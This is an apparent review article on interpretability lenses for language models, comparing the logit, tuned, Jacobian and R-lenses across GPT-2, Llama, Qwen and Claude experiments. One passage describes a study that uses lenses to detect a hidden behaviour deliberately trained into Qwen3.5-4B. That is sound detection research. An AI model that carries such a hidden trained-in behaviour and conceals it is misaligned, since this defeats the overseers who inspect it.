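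Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, introduced the lens in July 2026 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They asked how the final hidden states would change if one earlier hidden state changed slightly. The answer is a Jacobian, a matrix of derivatives. Its entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the change in coordinate $i$ of the final hidden state per unit of change in coordinate $j$ of the earlier one. The lens uses the average

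$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{x,\;s\le t}\left[\frac{\partial h_{L,t}}{\partial h_{\ell,s}}\right] ,$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $s$ is the position of the earlier hidden state and $t$ is the same position or a later one. The decoded probabilities are

$$\mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big) .$$

In the earlier "Paris" example, the tuned lens had to learn a matrix that swaps two coordinates. If the later layers swap them, their Jacobian is that matrix, so the Jacobian lens needs no training.

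The logit lens is the special case in which $J_\ell$ is the identity matrix $I$. The final hidden state is the current one plus all later updates, so at a single position

$$\frac{\partial h_{L,t}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}} = I + \sum_{k=\ell+1}^{L}\frac{\partial u_{k,t}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}} .$$

The logit lens keeps the first term and drops the sum. At the last layer the sum has no terms, so the two lenses give the same result.

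Averaging over prompts separates a general tendency to say a word from the word's use in one context. In a question about how many legs a spider has, strengthening the representation of "spider" makes "eight" a more likely output. In most other texts, it mainly makes "spider" more likely, and the average keeps that effect.

The average over later positions covers words that the model may say further on. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, which Anthropic invited, gives the example of "Michael Jordan", where a model retrieves "basketball" at the token "Jordan" even though it is unlikely to be the next word. The review attributes most of the Jacobian lens's measured advantage to these later positions, because versions restricted to the current position did only slightly better than the logit lens.

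The lens has no bias term, and it doesn't centre its input. If a hidden state is the layer's mean $\mu_\ell$ plus a deviation $e$, then

$$J_\ell h_\ell = J_\ell\mu_\ell + J_\ell e .$$

The first term is the same in every context, so the words whose scores it raises can appear in any reading. The Jacobian lens therefore needs a baseline too.

### Finding unspoken steps

Gurnee and colleagues compared the three lenses on prompts that require the model to work out a known concept that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. To name the colour of the fourth planet from the Sun, for example, the model has to identify Mars. The six sets of prompts covered two-step facts, associations, translation, arithmetic, rhymes and misspelled words. For each lens, the researchers measured how often the concept ranked among the top $k$ tokens at any layer, then combined the results for many values of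 $k$ into one score.

The Jacobian lens scored highest on all six sets. Its lead over the logit lens was small for two-step facts and associations, and large for the rest. The tuned lens came last and found almost nothing for associations and rhymes, where the next token at the tested position was a full stop or a line break.

On the planet prompt, the tuned lens showed "red" from layer 38 onward, on a scale where the last layer is 100. Gurnee and colleagues argue that a lens trained on final outputs learns to infer the answer from early clues and then shows it at every later layer. "Mars" also appeared in some of the tuned lens's readings, but at lower ranks. The test therefore shows that a reader who looks only at the top words can miss intermediate concepts that appear further down the list.

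To test whether the model uses these directions, they swapped the Jacobian lens's direction for the unspoken concept with its direction for another concept. Replacing "spider" with "ant" changed the number of legs in the answer from 8 to 6. On 50 two-step prompts, such swaps produced the intended answer 54% of the time for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swaps using the other lenses' directions worked less often.

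Swapping the concept ("spider") took effect at earlier layers than swapping the answer ("8"), by a median of about 17%. This suggests that the concept swap doesn't work only because the direction for "spider" already contains some of "8". In the review's replication on Qwen 3.6 27B, however, the two swaps were comparably effective on some prompts, so the separation may be less clear in other models.

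The readout scores count a concept found at any layer, so they don't establish that the Jacobian lens is better in early layers. The evidence comes from individual prompts. On the planet prompt, both lenses showed "Mars" and then "red" in the upper layers, but below layer 58 the logit lens gave fragments such as "vah", while the Jacobian lens showed "color" in the earlier of its readable layers. In *J-Space* (2026), an independent test on the 34-layer Gemma-3-4B, "spider" appeared after layer 26 with the logit lens and from layer 21 with the Jacobian lens. These gains are in the middle of the network or later.

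### Derivatives and regression

According to the review, the Jacobian lens differs from a trained lens because their matrices estimate different things. The trained lens uses regression to find the final state that usually accompanies a hidden state, including associations that later layers have yet to compute. The Jacobian lens uses a derivative, which measures the effect of a tiny change to the hidden state and so captures little of the processing in later layers.

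The contrast disappears in one special case. Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, consider an output $f(h)$ that depends only on the hidden state $h$. If $h$ follows a normal distribution, then

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial f}{\partial h}\right] = \mathrm{Cov}(f(h),h)\,\mathrm{Cov}(h)^{-1} .$$

The right-hand side is the least-squares regression matrix, so under these conditions averaging derivatives gives the same directions as fitting a regression with an intercept.

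Real transformers violate both conditions. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, point out that massive activations make hidden states far from normally distributed. The final state also depends on other positions in the text, whose content is correlated with $h$, and a regression can use that correlation. The methods therefore differ, but calling one causal and the other correlational doesn't tell us how large the difference is.

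### Why are early readings noisy?

In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the Jacobian lens starts to give coherent readings around layer 38 of 100. Before that, its top words rarely persist from one position to the next and almost never match the model's output. After about layer 92, the readings show the next token instead. Gurnee and colleagues compare the layers between these two points to the global workspace, a shared store of information in one theory of human consciousness.

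The tuned lens is not a real alternative at early layers. When Gurnee and colleagues removed its bias, its output became almost the same as the logit lens's. Its better predictions at these layers therefore came from the bias, which adds the same vector in every context. This test is close to the bias-only control that Belrose and colleagues did not report, and it supports the suspicion that the frequent tokens seen at early layers come from the lens.

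The noise could mean that early layers don't yet contain anything the model could put into words, or that they contain it in a form the lens can't decode. Gurnee and colleagues leave the question open, because statistics computed from the lens would look much the same either way.

One of their experiments did not use the lens. They replaced a country's embedding with a mixture of two countries' embeddings and followed the resulting hidden state through the layers. In early layers, it stayed between the states for the two pure countries, roughly in proportion to the mixture. From about layer 38, it settled near one or the other. The model does change at that depth, but a graded representation of two countries could still be readable. With unmixed embeddings, the country's name appeared in the Jacobian lens after only a few layers.

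The averaging gives a reason to suspect the lens. Ostrow and colleagues write the size of the lens's response to a direction $v$ of length 1 as a product:

$$\lVert J_\ell v\rVert = \rho_c\,\rho_\tau\,a .$$

Here $a$ is the average size of the direction's effect on final hidden states, $\rho_\tau$ is the fraction that remains after averaging over later positions, and $\rho_c$ is the fraction of that which remains after averaging over contexts. If an effect has length 1 in each of 1,000 contexts but points in unrelated directions, the average effect has length about 0.03. The lens can therefore miss information that matters in every context if later layers use it differently each time.

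In Qwen3-8B, Yan and colleagues found that errors from both the linear approximation and the non-normal distribution grew with distance from the output. They also improved the lens by keeping only the 10–20% of positions with the strongest effects, which suggests that the ordinary average contains avoidable noise.

### A case of lens failure in looped models

The Jacobian lens missed content in a looped transformer, which applies the same layers several times. Wang and Reid (2026), in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, tested Ouro-2.6B, which runs its 48 layers four times. A lens fitted to the final output showed punctuation throughout the first three loops. When they fitted a separate lens to the end of each loop, meaningful content appeared from the second loop onward.

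Ouro's training makes the hidden state at the end of every loop decodable into words. The next loop re-encodes that state nonlinearly, so a single matrix can't map the content across the loop boundary. In Huginn-0125, which repeats a four-layer core, the lens worked across only about two repetitions.

Ordinary transformers have no such boundaries, and their intermediate states aren't trained to be decodable, so the same repair can't be applied directly. But distance alone doesn't make every concept unreadable. Wang and Reid gave Qwen3.6-27B a riddle about a boot-shaped country and found that the lens could still recover "Italy" 39 layers before its target.

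### A modified lens finds earlier concepts

*R-lens making J-lens more faithful on early layers*, a post on the Alignment Forum, tests whether better derivatives reduce the noise. The R-lens treats the divisor in each normalisation as a constant and simplifies the derivatives of the feed-forward blocks, so that errors accumulate less on the way back from the output. The table gives the layer where each lens first showed a concept in some of the post's examples.

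| Token | Concept | R-lens | Jacobian lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| "sushi" | Japan | 2 | 14 |
| "Jordan", after "Michael" | basketball | 4 | 20 |
| "aganst" | against | 4 | never |

At the word "Verona", the R-lens ranked "Italy" first around layer 5, while the Jacobian lens ranked it below 1,000th. Across five kinds of prompts, the R-lens found more concepts than the Jacobian lens in every model except the smallest of each of the two types tested. Its advantage was largest in DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which has 284 billion parameters.

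The post concludes that early layers clearly do have something to read, and its examples make the opposite unlikely. But the examples involve facts closely tied to the current token, and the R-lens might supply some of them itself. The hidden state at layer 2 could encode only "sushi", with the link to Japan coming from the averaged effect of later layers. This risk is smaller than with a trained lens, because neurons that retrieve facts about sushi are probably inactive in most texts and contribute little to the average.

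The post also reports that in nearly all models, removing the R-lens direction for the unspoken concept reduced accuracy more than removing the corresponding Jacobian-lens or logit-lens direction. That test used 30 questions, and removing the direction for "Japan" could also damage the representation of "sushi".

Swapping concepts in the early layers would better distinguish the explanations. For example, if a prompt asks for the capital of the country where sushi originated, one could replace "Japan" with "Italy" at layer 2. If the answer changes to "Rome", later layers can use that direction as a representation of the country. If only changing the word "sushi" has this effect, the lens is probably showing an inference that the model has not yet made at that layer.

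The R-lens doesn't help with every task. *U-Space* (2026), a study of uncertainty in language models, found that the two lenses gave strongly correlated results and that the R-lens did no better in early layers.

### What went wrong on GPT-2?

The small GPT-2 experiment that exposed the logit lens's preference for frequent tokens was an attempt to replicate the Jacobian lens. On the same 60 prompts, the Jacobian lens gave the model's chosen token a worse median rank than the logit lens did at all 11 layers tested in the smallest GPT-2. For GPT-2 medium, which has 355 million parameters, the post lists the Jacobian lens as better at one of 23 layers. But the median ranks at that layer were 221 for the Jacobian lens and 220 for the logit lens, a near tie that slightly favours the logit lens.

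This is weaker evidence against the lens than it seems. Gurnee and colleagues also found that the Jacobian lens predicted Claude's next token worse than the logit lens through most of the network. The Jacobian lens is meant to find words that the model might say at some point, but the GPT-2 experiment didn't test for unspoken concepts. The logit lens also works unusually well on GPT-2.

The small amount of fitting data is probably not the main problem. The author got similar results with 30 sequences and with 150. Gurnee and colleagues' Jacobian lens beat both other lenses when fitted on about 10. *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) found that, in the vision-language model Qwen3-VL-8B, the lens's directions had nearly the same pattern of similarity across layers with 100 prompts as with 1,000.

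A second GPT-2 result is harder to dismiss because it concerns predicting later tokens, which is closer to the lens's purpose. At layer 9 of the smallest model, the Jacobian lens also did worse on each of the next five tokens, by 8 to 9 nats, which corresponds to probabilities at least 3,000 times lower. Still, most tokens in a text are ordinary words and punctuation, and the lens has no bias term to favour them.

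### Frequent tokens and good ranks

A decoder can get a good median rank without using the hidden state. If more than half of the correct tokens are among the 100 most frequent, a decoder that always ranks tokens by frequency will give the correct token a median rank of 100 or better, out of the 50,257 tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary.

Both lenses got some of this help from the vector that GPT-2's final LayerNorm adds. When the author subtracted its contribution, the Jacobian lens's median rank at the earliest layer worsened from 2,759 to 40,992. Random guessing would give about 25,000, so without the vector the lens systematically ranked the right tokens low, perhaps because it favoured rare tokens in every context.

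With only the largest 1% of its matrix entries kept, the Jacobian lens beat the logit lens at 7 of 11 layers, but rogue dimensions produced this apparent success. The kept entries traced back to two of GPT-2's known outlier dimensions. The reduced matrix gave almost the same output for every prompt, which was enough to score well on the rank metric. Only nine different tokens ranked first across the 60 prompts, all of them filler such as commas and spaces.

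The start of each text also distorted the fit. Leaving out the first 16 positions improved the average rank in early layers from 8,320 to 1,937, and leaving out the first 32 improved it to 408. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* notes that Anthropic's code skips the first 16 because they include attention sinks. GPT-2 has massive activations only at the first token, so these activations can't directly explain the further gain from skipping 32 positions instead of 16.

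Repeated words are a problem in newer models too. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* used the lenses to decode the weight changes from training a hidden behaviour into Qwen3.5-4B. Compared with the logit lens, the Jacobian lens improved the median rank of words naming that behaviour in 10 of 12 settings. It rarely improved their rank when the study combined all layers, because the same unrelated words scored highly in many of them. Decoding unrelated directions of the same length would show which words score highly regardless of the lens's input.

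## Do conclusions change when the lens changes?

Some conclusions change with the lens. With the tuned lens, a model's first layers appear to predict frequent words, whereas the logit lens decodes the same hidden states into mostly rare ones. Other findings, such as how accuracy grows across GPT-2's layers, look similar with both lenses. Agreement between the lenses makes a finding less likely to be an artifact of one of them, but it doesn't show that the model uses the decoded information, because both lenses only read hidden states. To test whether the model uses it, researchers have to change a hidden state and see whether the output changes.

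### Do early layers guess frequent words?

The claim comes from *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, which had GPT-2 XL, Pythia-6.9B, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B predict the next token in Wikipedia paragraphs cut at random points. At Pythia's first layer, the tuned lens predicted one of the ten most frequent tokens more than 75% of the time, although these tokens make up only about a quarter of the text.

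The logit lens can't confirm or refute this claim, because rare tokens dominate its early readings and also make up almost the entire vocabulary. The claim therefore depends entirely on the tuned lens, which predicts frequent tokens when a hidden state contains little information about the output. The paper tests for this bias by comparing average probabilities and by retraining the lens with "the" almost removed from the loss, but these tests don't rule it out.

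In Pythia-6.9B, the final layer changed most first-layer predictions, including nearly all of those outside the 1,000 most frequent tokens. The paper takes this as evidence of heavy refinement. But a lens that returned a default token would also produce a high rate of changed predictions, because a default of "the" counts as changed whenever the model's final prediction is another word.

The same problem affects the related finding that easy words need fewer layers. When the model's final prediction was a determiner such as "the", it first ranked top around layer 5 on average, compared with about layer 20 for nouns, verbs and adjectives. If the lens returns frequent tokens by default, "the" will seem to be settled early without any computation. The paper checked this result by counting how often the top token at each layer matched the final one, but it used the tuned lens there too. Shuffling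 the early readings between contexts would show how many matches are due to the default.

One experiment doesn't use a lens, but it tests a different claim. On multiple-choice questions, the tuned lens shows the valid options reaching the top ranks in the first half of the network, before the model chooses between them. The experiment to check this involved copying the hidden state at the answer position of a film-review prompt, with the options "positive" and "negative", into the same layer of the model's run on an exam question with options A to D. Pythia-6.9B still answered with a letter when the copied state came from an early layer, but answered "positive" or "negative" when it came from a late one.

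The switch happened near the layer where the tuned lens first ranked only valid options at the top. The switch and the lens's transition also matched in GPT-2 XL and Llama 2 7B. They did not match in Llama 3 8B, where words such as "neutral" stayed among the top predictions and the lens placed the transition too late. This is good evidence that the tuned lens can locate a real change in some models.

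Recovery after an early copy is not evidence for the frequent-word guesses, because later attention blocks can still read the exam question and restore what the answer position needs, whether or not the first layer contained a guess such as "the". No experiment in the paper changes the supposed guess itself and measures the effect on the output, so an effect of training the lens could still fully explain the early pattern.

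### Does Llama 2 pass through English?

In *Do Llamas Work in English?*, Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) asked whether Llama 2 uses English internally when it writes in other languages. Almost 90% of its training text is English and 0.13% is Chinese. In one task, a prompt listed four French words with their Chinese translations, then gave "fleur" and left its translation blank. They chose words whose Chinese and English translations are both single tokens, then used the logit lens to compute the probability of "花" and of "flower" at every layer.

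In the first half of the network, neither the English nor the Chinese word had noticeable probability. The English word's probability rose sharply around the middle and then declined, while the Chinese word's grew slowly, overtook it and peaked in the last five layers. The pattern appeared in the 7B, 13B and 70B models, and when the task was to fill in a missing word. When the model only had to repeat a Chinese word, Chinese rose alongside English. In German, French and Russian, English still rose first in the repetition task, though less clearly than in the other tasks.

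Wendler and colleagues suggest that the difference is due to tokenisation. All their Chinese words were single tokens, compared with 55% of the French, 43% of the German and 13% of the Russian ones. The English detour seems weaker where the target language has its own token for the word. Part of the effect may therefore reflect which words the lens can display with the model's vocabulary.

The early layers provide no evidence about language, because the lens's output there has an entropy of about 14 bits, close to the 15 bits of a uniform distribution over Llama 2's 32,000 tokens. The output would look much the same whether the hidden state encoded French, English or something without a language.

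The middle layers are more informative. A general preference for English can't explain why "flower" ranks first among thousands of English tokens, so the hidden state must contain something about the meaning. But it could explain why "flower" scores higher than "花". If the English token's score is only 3 points higher, the softmax makes it about 20 times as probable, so a slight tilt towards English can make the state look almost purely English.

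Wendler and colleagues themselves prefer a reading along these lines. They propose that the middle layers represent concepts that lie closer to English words than to others, and that the model doesn't translate into English first. They support this with a measure called token energy, which compares the direction of a hidden state $h$ with the unembedding vectors $w_v$:

$$E(h)^2 = \frac{\mathrm{mean}_{v}\,\cos^2(w_v, h)}{\mathrm{mean}_{v,v'}\,\cos^2(w_v, w_{v'})} .$$

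In the 80-layer model, the energy stayed around 20% until layer 70 and then rose to 30%, just as Chinese became dominant. They infer that most of a middle-layer hidden state lies in directions that hardly affect the next word.

Whether 20% is low depends on the baseline. The formula compares a hidden state with a random token rather than a random vector. A random vector with $d$ coordinates has an average squared cosine of $1/d$ with any token, so its energy is about $1/(c\sqrt{d})$, where $c$ is the root-mean-square cosine between unembedding vectors. In the 70B model, $d$ is 8,192, so a random vector has an energy of 22% if $c$ is 0.05, about the same as the measured value, and 55% if $c$ is 0.02. The rise near the output doesn't depend on this baseline, so it is better evidence than the low level before it.

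### Would a tuned lens hide the English words?

Wendler and colleagues rejected the tuned lens because it is trained to map hidden states to the final, non-English prediction, even if those states correspond to English. This training would "optimize away" the signal they were looking for.

A tuned lens can show an answer before the model has computed it. Suppose that a hidden state contains one direction for the concept of a flower and another for the instruction to answer in Chinese. The lens's translator can learn to add 10 to the scores of both "flower" and "花" when the first direction is present, and 5 to the score of every Chinese token when the second is present. The lens then makes "花" about 150 times as probable as "flower", although the model may not combine the two directions until much later. Gurnee and colleagues saw something similar on their planet prompt, where the tuned lens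 showed the answer "red" early and the intermediate step "Mars" only at lower ranks.

But the outcome would depend on the text used to train the lens. If Chinese were as rare in that text as in Llama 2's training data, getting Chinese words right would hardly reduce the loss, and the translator might still produce English words. Wendler and colleagues give a sound reason for their choice of lens, but they support it with argument rather than experiment. Training one set of translators on English text and another on Chinese text would show how much of the English reading a lens can hide.

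Switching to the tuned lens would therefore be a one-sided test. The claim would be much stronger if English words still appeared in the middle layers, but their disappearance would be inconclusive because the lens might have removed them. The Jacobian lens would be a fairer alternative, since it isn't trained to match the output, although averaging its derivatives over mostly English text could introduce a bias toward English.

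The English detour also varies between models. *Getting More from Less* (2024) applied the logit lens to Qwen1.5, whose training is less centred on English, and found no English output in the intermediate layers. Qwen1.5 may take no such detour, or the logit lens may be unable to decode its middle layers. *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* (2025) can't serve as an independent check on the logit lens because it used the same lens, on Llama. It again found the early layers harder to interpret than the later ones. Cosine comparisons between translations can't establish whether a model passes through English either, because two vectors can be similar without representing English.

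### What does patching add to the English claim?

Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *Language Defaults Before Content*, looked for evidence that doesn't need a lens. They paired two prompts to translate the same sentence, one that a model handled well (for example, Hindi to English) and one that it handled badly (Kashmiri to Chinese). They then copied the last token's hidden state from the successful prompt into the failing one, one layer at a time. As controls, they instead copied the hidden state for a different sentence, or the average over all successful prompts.

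In Gemma-3-4B, copying a state from a prompt that asked for English had almost no effect before layer 15. It improved the match with the English reference translation by 8.0 points on a 100-point scale at layer 15 and by 28.5 points at layer 16. Copying a state from the wrong sentence improved the match by 7.8 and 28.5 points, so at layer 16 the copy supplied the language and not the content.

Content arrived one layer later. On multiple-choice reading questions, copying the state for the same question gave 22% accuracy at layer 16 and 71% at layer 17. Copying a state from a different question left accuracy near the 25% expected by chance. When the successful prompt asked for a language other than English, the output usually switched to that language only in layers 22 to 24, if at all. The order was the same in three models.

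| Model | Total layers | Output switches to English | Content transfers | Other target languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 34 | 16 | 17 | 24 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 32 | 18 | 19 | 28 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 13 | 14 | 24 |

The late switch to a specific language fits what Wendler and colleagues saw with the logit lens, and Qian and Scherrer's logit-lens readings agreed with their patching results. This part of the claim now has causal evidence as well as decoding evidence.

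The evidence for an English stage is weaker. Qian and Scherrer describe the signal at layer 16 as an English default, but in all the pairs behind that result, the successful prompt had asked for English. The experiment therefore shows that a request for English takes effect early, but not that a model preparing a Chinese answer goes through an English state. Testing that would require copying a middle-layer state from a prompt that asks for Chinese into one that asks for a third language, and seeing whether the model answers in English.

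The study also gives an example of information that is easy to decode but has little effect on the output language. In layers 24 and 25, 50 features from a sparse autoencoder captured 91–95% of the difference between prompts asking for Norwegian Nynorsk and Swedish, or for Ukrainian and Russian. Yet copying the whole hidden state at layer 24 changed the output language in only 6–7% of cases, compared with 0–3% without copying. In contrast, the top 50 features at layer 15 captured only 48% of the direction that did switch the output to English, and adding or removing selected features never produced the switch.

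Qian and Scherrer changed only the last token's state, so other positions may have kept the model writing in the original language. Still, decoding "Swedish" from that state with a second lens would not add evidence that the state controls the output.

### Findings that kept their shape

*Darkness Visible* compared the logit lens and the tuned lens on the smallest GPT-2 and described three phases: slow early growth in accuracy, rapid growth in the later middle layers, and a final adjustment. The table gives the average gain per layer in percentage points, calculated from the paper's reported accuracy in predicting the actual next token.

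| Layers | Logit lens | Tuned lens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3 | 5.5 |
| 2–5 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| 6–7 | 2.5 | 3.2 |
| 8–10 | 6.2 | 5.3 |
| 11–12 | 4.8 | 2.1 |

Both lenses show little progress in layers 2 to 5 and the fastest progress in layers 8 to 10. Accuracy passes half its final value at layer 8 with the tuned lens and at layer 9 with the logit lens. But the last two layers appear to contribute more than twice as much with the logit lens as with the tuned lens, so any estimate of their contribution depends on the lens. GPT-2 is also an easy case for this comparison, because the logit lens works unusually well on it.

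*Surrogate Fidelity* tested whether five Qwen and Llama models respond alike when a sentence is deleted from a prompt containing a passage and a true-or-false question about it. It used the logit lens at each layer to measure how much the deletion changed the score of "true" relative to "false", then correlated these changes between models. The squared correlation was at most about 0.08 in the first 55% of the layers, rose sharply until about 70% depth and reached 0.40 at the output. But the size of the change in the hidden state already agreed well between models in early layers.

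A lens that can't decode early layers would produce this late rise even if the models agreed from the start. The paper therefore trained tuned lenses on separate questions from the same dataset, repeated the analysis on 100 new prompts, and found no sign that the choice of lens mattered much. This check is relevant because tuned lenses are trained to detect any early sign of the answer, but it used a single training run and few depths. Accounting for a baseline changes the size of the effect more than changing the lens does. Random directions had a squared correlation of about 0.11 at the output, which leaves roughly 0.29 specific to the answer.

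Third, *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* found that a sparse autoencoder feature was often active at a single layer for a given token, but that this layer differed between tokens. The variance of the active layer was about 100 times as large across tokens as within one token.

The findings remained qualitatively similar after tuned-lens translation in the three Pythia models tested, so representational drift is unlikely to explain them for features that affect the next token. The test is weaker for other information, because a translator learns only from the model's output and isn't trained to align directions that don't affect it.

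### Do layer patterns hold across models?

A finding can survive a change of lens in one model and still fail in the next. *DoLa* (2023) introduced a decoding method based on the idea that factual knowledge emerges in later layers. It uses the logit lens to get a distribution $q_\ell$ from each candidate layer, selects the layer $m$ whose distribution differs most from the final one, $q_L$, and favours tokens whose probability has grown most since then:

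$$m = \arg\max_{\ell}\ \mathrm{JSD}(q_L, q_\ell), \qquad \mathrm{score}(v) = \log\frac{q_L(v)}{q_m(v)} .$$

The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) is the average KL divergence of two distributions from their midpoint. Suppose the final layer gives a wrong answer a probability of 0.4 and the right one 0.3, while the earlier layer gives them 0.2 and 0.05. The wrong answer's probability has doubled and the right answer's has grown sixfold, so DoLa picks the right answer. If the earlier layer instead gave both answers 0.001, DoLa would still rank the wrong answer first.

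Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025), in *Steering off Course*, tested the method on ten models from seven families. The table shows accuracy on TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions, and on FACTOR, which tests whether a model prefers factual continuations of news text.

| Model | TruthfulQA, normal | TruthfulQA, DoLa | FACTOR, normal | FACTOR, DoLa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B | 26% | 32% | 58% | 63% |
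| Pythia 6.9B | 23% | 26% | 51% | 48% |
| Llama 2 7B | 29% | 29% | 72% | 73% |
| Llama 3 8B | 32% | 32% | 76% | 76% |
| Mistral 7B | 32% | 32% | 76% | 76% |
| OLMo 7B | 25% | 25% | 67% | 67% |
| Qwen 2 7B | 39% | 37% | 69% | 68% |
| Llama 2 70B | 37% | 34% | 83% | 82% |
| Llama 3 70B | 35% | 35% | 85% | 86% |
| Qwen 2 72B | 44% | 39% | 82% | 82% |

Only the first Llama model, from the family in the original study, improved clearly on both tests. These results are the best from a search over settings, which should favour DoLa. Da Silva and colleagues also found that the original study had skipped a normalisation step. Correcting this lowered DoLa's result for Llama 7B on a second TruthfulQA score from 0.64 to 0.52, compared with 0.41 for normal decoding.

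They then tracked the probabilities of right and wrong answers across the layers. The patterns differed between models, but in the four models they plotted for TruthfulQA, both probabilities stayed low and then rose at the same layer. An earlier layer therefore gave DoLa little information for telling right answers from wrong ones.

DoLa is meant to choose a layer for each token, but *PruneCD* (2025) found that in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct it almost always chose the lowest candidate, which was layer 16 when the candidates were layers 16 to 31 and layer 0 when they were layers 0 to 15. This is probably because the logit lens omits more updates at earlier layers, so DoLa mostly selects the layer where the lens is furthest from the output.

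Kim, Yoo and Oh (2025), in *On the Effect of Uncertainty on Layer-wise Inference Dynamics*, reached a related conclusion with the tuned lens. Across five models and 11 multiple-choice datasets, the probability of the chosen answer rose abruptly at similar layers whether the answer was right or wrong. They inferred that models settle on an answer at a similar depth regardless of uncertainty.

Kim and colleagues' own correlations suggest that wrong answers settle slightly later than right ones. The delay appeared in 81 of 85 combinations of model and dataset, and 27 of the correlations were above 0.3. Da Silva and colleagues' logit-lens curves partly support a shared depth, but they compare right and wrong options within a question, while Kim and colleagues compare questions the model got right with questions it got wrong. Decoding Kim and colleagues' hidden states with the logit lens would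 test whether the shared depth, or the small delay for wrong answers, depends on the trained translators.
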